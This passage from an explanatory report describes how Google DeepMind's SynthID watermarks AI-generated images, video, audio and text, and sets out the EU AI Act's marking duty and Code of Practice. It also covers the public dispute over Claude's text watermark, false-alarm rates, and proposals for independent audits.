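During training, DeepMind tests the networks against stronger attacks than it expects in practice. It also makes each mark depend on the image, so that a mark taken from one image is unlikely to work on another. Some randomness makes the marks harder to predict. Limiting access to the networks and the number of detector queries gives attackers less information. However, guarding against more kinds of attack can make the mark more visible or less reliable.

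Secrecy matters more here than for text, where Google could publish the code and keep only the key secret. Gowal and colleagues say that publishing the image networks would make the watermark particularly easy to remove. They would like to develop a watermark that anyone could verify through a cryptographic signature, but this would probably require a larger payload.

In 2026, an independent developer claimed to have reverse-engineered the image watermark, but Google said the published tool does not work as claimed. The website AI Productivity noted that neither side had produced a rigorous third-party test.

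### Video and audio

SynthID watermarks each frame of a video and the soundtrack separately. According to PPC Land, Gemini can therefore report, for example, a watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds but none in the visuals. This could mean someone added AI-generated speech to real footage.

A video gives the detector many frames to check, but each one could trigger a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked frames and the errors were independent, an unmarked ten-second clip with 240 frames would have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The real risk would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the system still needs a sound way to combine their scores. The SynthID-Image paper doesn't explain how Google does this.

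For audio, SynthID first converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. It adds the mark to this picture, then converts the result back into sound in a way designed to keep the mark inaudible. The detector can look for the mark at different points in a track, which helps when only part of the track is AI-generated.

Google DeepMind says the audio mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but gives no detection rates with that claim. Gowal and colleagues think their conclusions about deployment also apply to audio, but they tested only still images, so the 99.72% result can't be applied to songs or video clips.

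An advantage of video and audio is that the encoder can watermark the early parts while the model is still generating the rest, so most of the watermarking adds no delay.

### Why an old encoder can't simply be replaced

Decoders run on Google's own computers, so Google can improve them at any time, but it can't change the marks in files that people have already downloaded and shared. If it introduced an encoder with a different kind of mark, Google would still have to detect the old kind for as long as those files remained in use.

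Weaknesses in an encoder therefore last longer than weaknesses in a decoder. A decoder update may stop attackers who have found a way to fool it, but if the marks themselves are too predictable, a better encoder helps only with new files. So Gowal and colleagues prioritize threats that they have to address in the encoder before it goes into use.

They also expect several versions to be in circulation eventually. Checking for all of them will take more computing power and complicate the decision rule. It may also preserve old vulnerabilities, because a forger could imitate the weakest mark that the detector still accepts.

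## Whether watermarking works as a legal duty on AI companies

Since August 2026, EU law has required AI companies to mark what their models generate. The usefulness of this duty depends partly on what people can learn by checking a file for a mark.

### What a detector result proves

The website that Google opened to the public in October 2026 accepts 20 file formats: 11 for images, three for video and six for audio. It gives one of two answers, which Rijo explains from the site's FAQ. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, and "Watermark not detected" means that the detector found no confident signal. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry a mark.

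A positive detection is evidence that a model was involved, but the content may still be true. An accurate diagram made with Gemini carries the same kind of mark as a fake photograph of a riot. The model may also have made only part of the file, as Google notes on its help page for Gemini.

A file that gets a negative answer may still be AI-generated, because its generator may not use SynthID or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. The FAQ advises people to gather more than one piece of evidence before they decide.

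Google publishes no error rates for the website, but it concedes in the FAQ that in very rare cases the detector flags a file that never had a watermark. Even a low error rate can produce many false flags when the detector checks many files. In the earlier example of a million images, 1% of them marked, the rates from DeepMind's harshest test of SynthID-O (99.72% true positives and 0.1% false positives) would produce about 9,972 correct flags and 990 false ones.

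| Uploads | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 marked images | 9,972 | 28 |
| 990,000 unmarked images | 990 | 989,010 |

As before, about one in eleven alarms is false (990 of 10,962). If only 0.1% of uploads carried a watermark, about half the alarms would be false.

The detector misses only 28 marked images in this example. But if 200,000 of the unmarked images came from AI generators that don't use SynthID, about a fifth of the "not detected" answers would be for AI images.

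These rates are assumed, and outsiders would struggle to measure them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tester would need to check about 10,000 unmarked images to see ten false alarms, but the website sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act says that AI-generated audio, images, video and text must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

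The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not cover source code, very short strings of text, output that only other machines will process, or systems that only assist with standard editing.

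The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Other companies must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those methods individually.

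The Code requires images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of up to 200 tokens doesn't need one. Companies must offer a free detector, which must be open to the public if the public may see the content. They can restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable.

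Signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that checkers otherwise have to try each company's system in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the permitted solutions:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
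- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- another method that works comparably well.

Google signed the Code on 24 July 2026 and, according to PPC Land, cited its SynthID partnerships as its way of meeting the interoperability requirement. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission (2026) lists only 95 signatories to the section on marking and detection. The total overstates the commitment to watermarking because the Code has a separate section for organisations that only use AI systems.

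Viewers won't know a hidden watermark is there unless they check for it. Article 50(4) therefore requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly, and they can't rely on the AI company's watermark to do this.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The act doesn't cover text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require hidden labels in file metadata but only encourage watermarks.

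### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Text watermarking drew little public attention until Anthropic adopted it. On 11 August 2026, the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduced an Anthropic help page saying that new Claude models would watermark their text wherever the company offers them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that users got no visible label and could not turn the watermark off, and that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a help-page update instead of a product announcement.

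Three days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) described the mark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach". PPC Land's report that Anthropic had not adopted SynthID is misleading, because Anthropic uses Google DeepMind's published method. Anthropic has its own key, however, so Google's detector can't read Claude's mark.

Nemecek and colleagues describe the reaction as the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. Thousands of people joined the online discussion, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool said to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

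Users objected that the watermark would make Claude's output worse, especially its code, and that it secretly identified them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others said nobody could escape it. Tests of the published method support neither claim, because light editing usually leaves enough of the watermark to detect and a thorough paraphrase usually destroys it.

Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, and cited Google's experiment with Gemini users. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts also rejected the claim that watermarking degrades AI writing. On code, Anthropic said that the effect would be negligible because the watermark acts only where Claude has a free choice of words, such as in comments. That is plausible, but Nemecek and colleagues found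 a three-point drop in working programs on one of two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), so only a test on Claude could settle the question.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a communications team could end up with an AI mark on its own press release after using Claude to clean up, format or translate it. Anthropic answered that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a mark. A translation does carry one, even if every idea in it is the human author's, because Claude picks every word. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

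By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed many older models as supporting watermarks too. On six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The text detector was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses, so most Claude users couldn't check their own text.

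### The case for marking at the source

Google and the Commission both favour having companies mark the output of the models they run. Gowal and colleagues doubt that detection alone will keep up. The Code describes forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, as too immature to meet the law's requirements. A company can add the mark when its model produces the output, while it knows for certain where the output came from.

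The argument for using several layers is that metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. The Code concludes that no single technique is enough in most cases.

A legal duty also reduces the risk that a company will lose users by watermarking its text. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of text watermarks, reports that OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT but didn't release it, partly because feedback suggested that people might use the service less. If every major provider has to watermark its text, users have less reason to switch. Anthropic made a similar point when it stressed to its customers that other developers would be adding watermarks too.

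However, Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two layers may conflict once someone edits a file. If the signed metadata contradicts the watermark in the text, a checker has to decide which to believe. Google also has reservations about the EU's approach. PPC Land (2026) called parts of Google's statement on signing the Code "openly critical".

### Open-weight models, rewriting and false accusations

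Sceptics reply that the people most likely to deceive others can avoid the mark. SynthID-Text works in the software that picks each word, so someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can skip that step. The Code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, but it can't control what users do with a downloaded copy. For open-source systems, it is enough for the documentation to advise users against stripping metadata.

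This is a strong objection to treating watermarks as a defence against organised disinformation, but a weaker one to the duty as a whole. Many people share AI-generated content without trying to hide where it came from, and they often make it with popular products whose providers must comply. A mark can help a reader identify that content, even if it does nothing about a propagandist using an open-weight model.

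Rewriting poses a similar problem. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't harm quality. A legal deadline won't change that, but the AI Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, so a provider can comply with a mark that a determined person could remove.

Dang and colleagues concluded that text watermarks were not ready for use because they made models less useful. The effect ranged from moderate to significant, depending on the model and the type of watermark. Their finding is a good reason to test each system, but it doesn't show that SynthID-Text is unfit for prose. Later tests of it on prose found almost no loss.

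The risk of false accusations is harder to dismiss. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2024 that it was withholding its text watermark because it was concerned that people could get around the mark, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at ChatGPT's scale. It also worried about the effect on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write.

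OpenAI has since changed course and now marks images with SynthID and text for EU users with textGrain. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. The law now requires a text watermark, so OpenAI's adoption of one doesn't show that its earlier concerns have been resolved.

If a university checked 20,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a detector with a 1% false positive rate, the level in several tests of SynthID-Text, would wrongly flag about 200. Restricting text detectors to experts may not prevent this, because the Code counts educational organisations among the expert users who should have access.

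Researchers have found that classifiers, which schools have used to detect AI text, flag non-native English writers more often, apparently because a limited vocabulary makes their text more predictable. Watermark detectors have an advantage here because they look for a pattern tied to a secret key, so that finding doesn't directly apply to them. But if a student asks an AI model to polish an essay, a detector may correctly find a watermark and a teacher may misread the result as proof of cheating.

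### Who can check the companies' claims

Nemecek and colleagues argue that both sides of the Claude dispute made claims that nobody outside Anthropic could check. Researchers can test the published SynthID-Text method on open-weight models, but the results don't show how Anthropic or Google has set it up. Nemecek and colleagues found one exception, Anthropic's assurance that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters and count the tokens, and the inspections so far support the assurance.

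The claim that the watermark could identify users is the hardest to settle. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could give each customer a different key and test text against all of them. If the average g-value was about 0.5 with every key except one, that key would identify the customer whose account produced the text.

With many customers, the company would need long texts or a strict threshold, because testing a thousand keys at a false positive rate of 1% would produce about ten chance matches on average. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, and there is no evidence that it assigns keys in this way.

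Nemecek and colleagues may overstate slightly when they say that no outside test could distinguish one shared key from separate keys for each customer. Two accounts with the same key should favour the same words after the same four tokens, so a researcher who collected enough responses from both might be able to tell whether their keys differ. But a match between two accounts wouldn't show how the company treats its other customers, and a difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a routine change of key. Someone would still have to inspect how the company manages its keys.

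The researchers make five proposals:

- Companies should release matched outputs, generated with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of just yes or no.
- They should disclose their settings, including the watermark's strength and whether they switch it off for predictable text.
- Independent auditors should examine how companies manage their keys and run their detectors.
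- Everyone should use a common testing protocol, with results broken down by language and type of content.
- Companies should provide a common way to submit text to their detectors and get back a score with stated error rates.

Any company could act on the first two by itself. Matched outputs, for example, would show whether the watermark harms Claude's code, and producing them takes little more than changing a setting. A common protocol matters because published results are hard to compare. Nemecek and colleagues, for instance, found very different detection rates for SynthID-Text than Chen and colleagues did.

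One objection is that openness could help attackers remove watermarks, because they could keep editing a text until its score fell below the threshold. DeepMind limits access to its image detector for similar reasons. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that companies give scores only to accredited parties. They also argue that disclosing the settings wouldn't make removal easier, because attackers can remove a watermark by paraphrasing the text without knowing the settings.

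Nemecek and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the Code specifies none of what is missing. It sets a deadline for interoperable detection and promises independent researchers, journalists and fact-checkers free access to detectors, with no limit on requests. Google's public website has daily limits, so it doesn't meet that promise on its own. Nemecek and colleagues also say that source code falls under the same detection duty as other text, but the Commission's guidance excludes it.

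Their central criticism still holds. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code lets companies show compliance through their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also notes that providers will rely on internal testing at first. Regulators may therefore see evidence that users and independent researchers can't. If the Code proves inadequate, Article 50(7) allows the Commission to set binding common rules for marking and detection.
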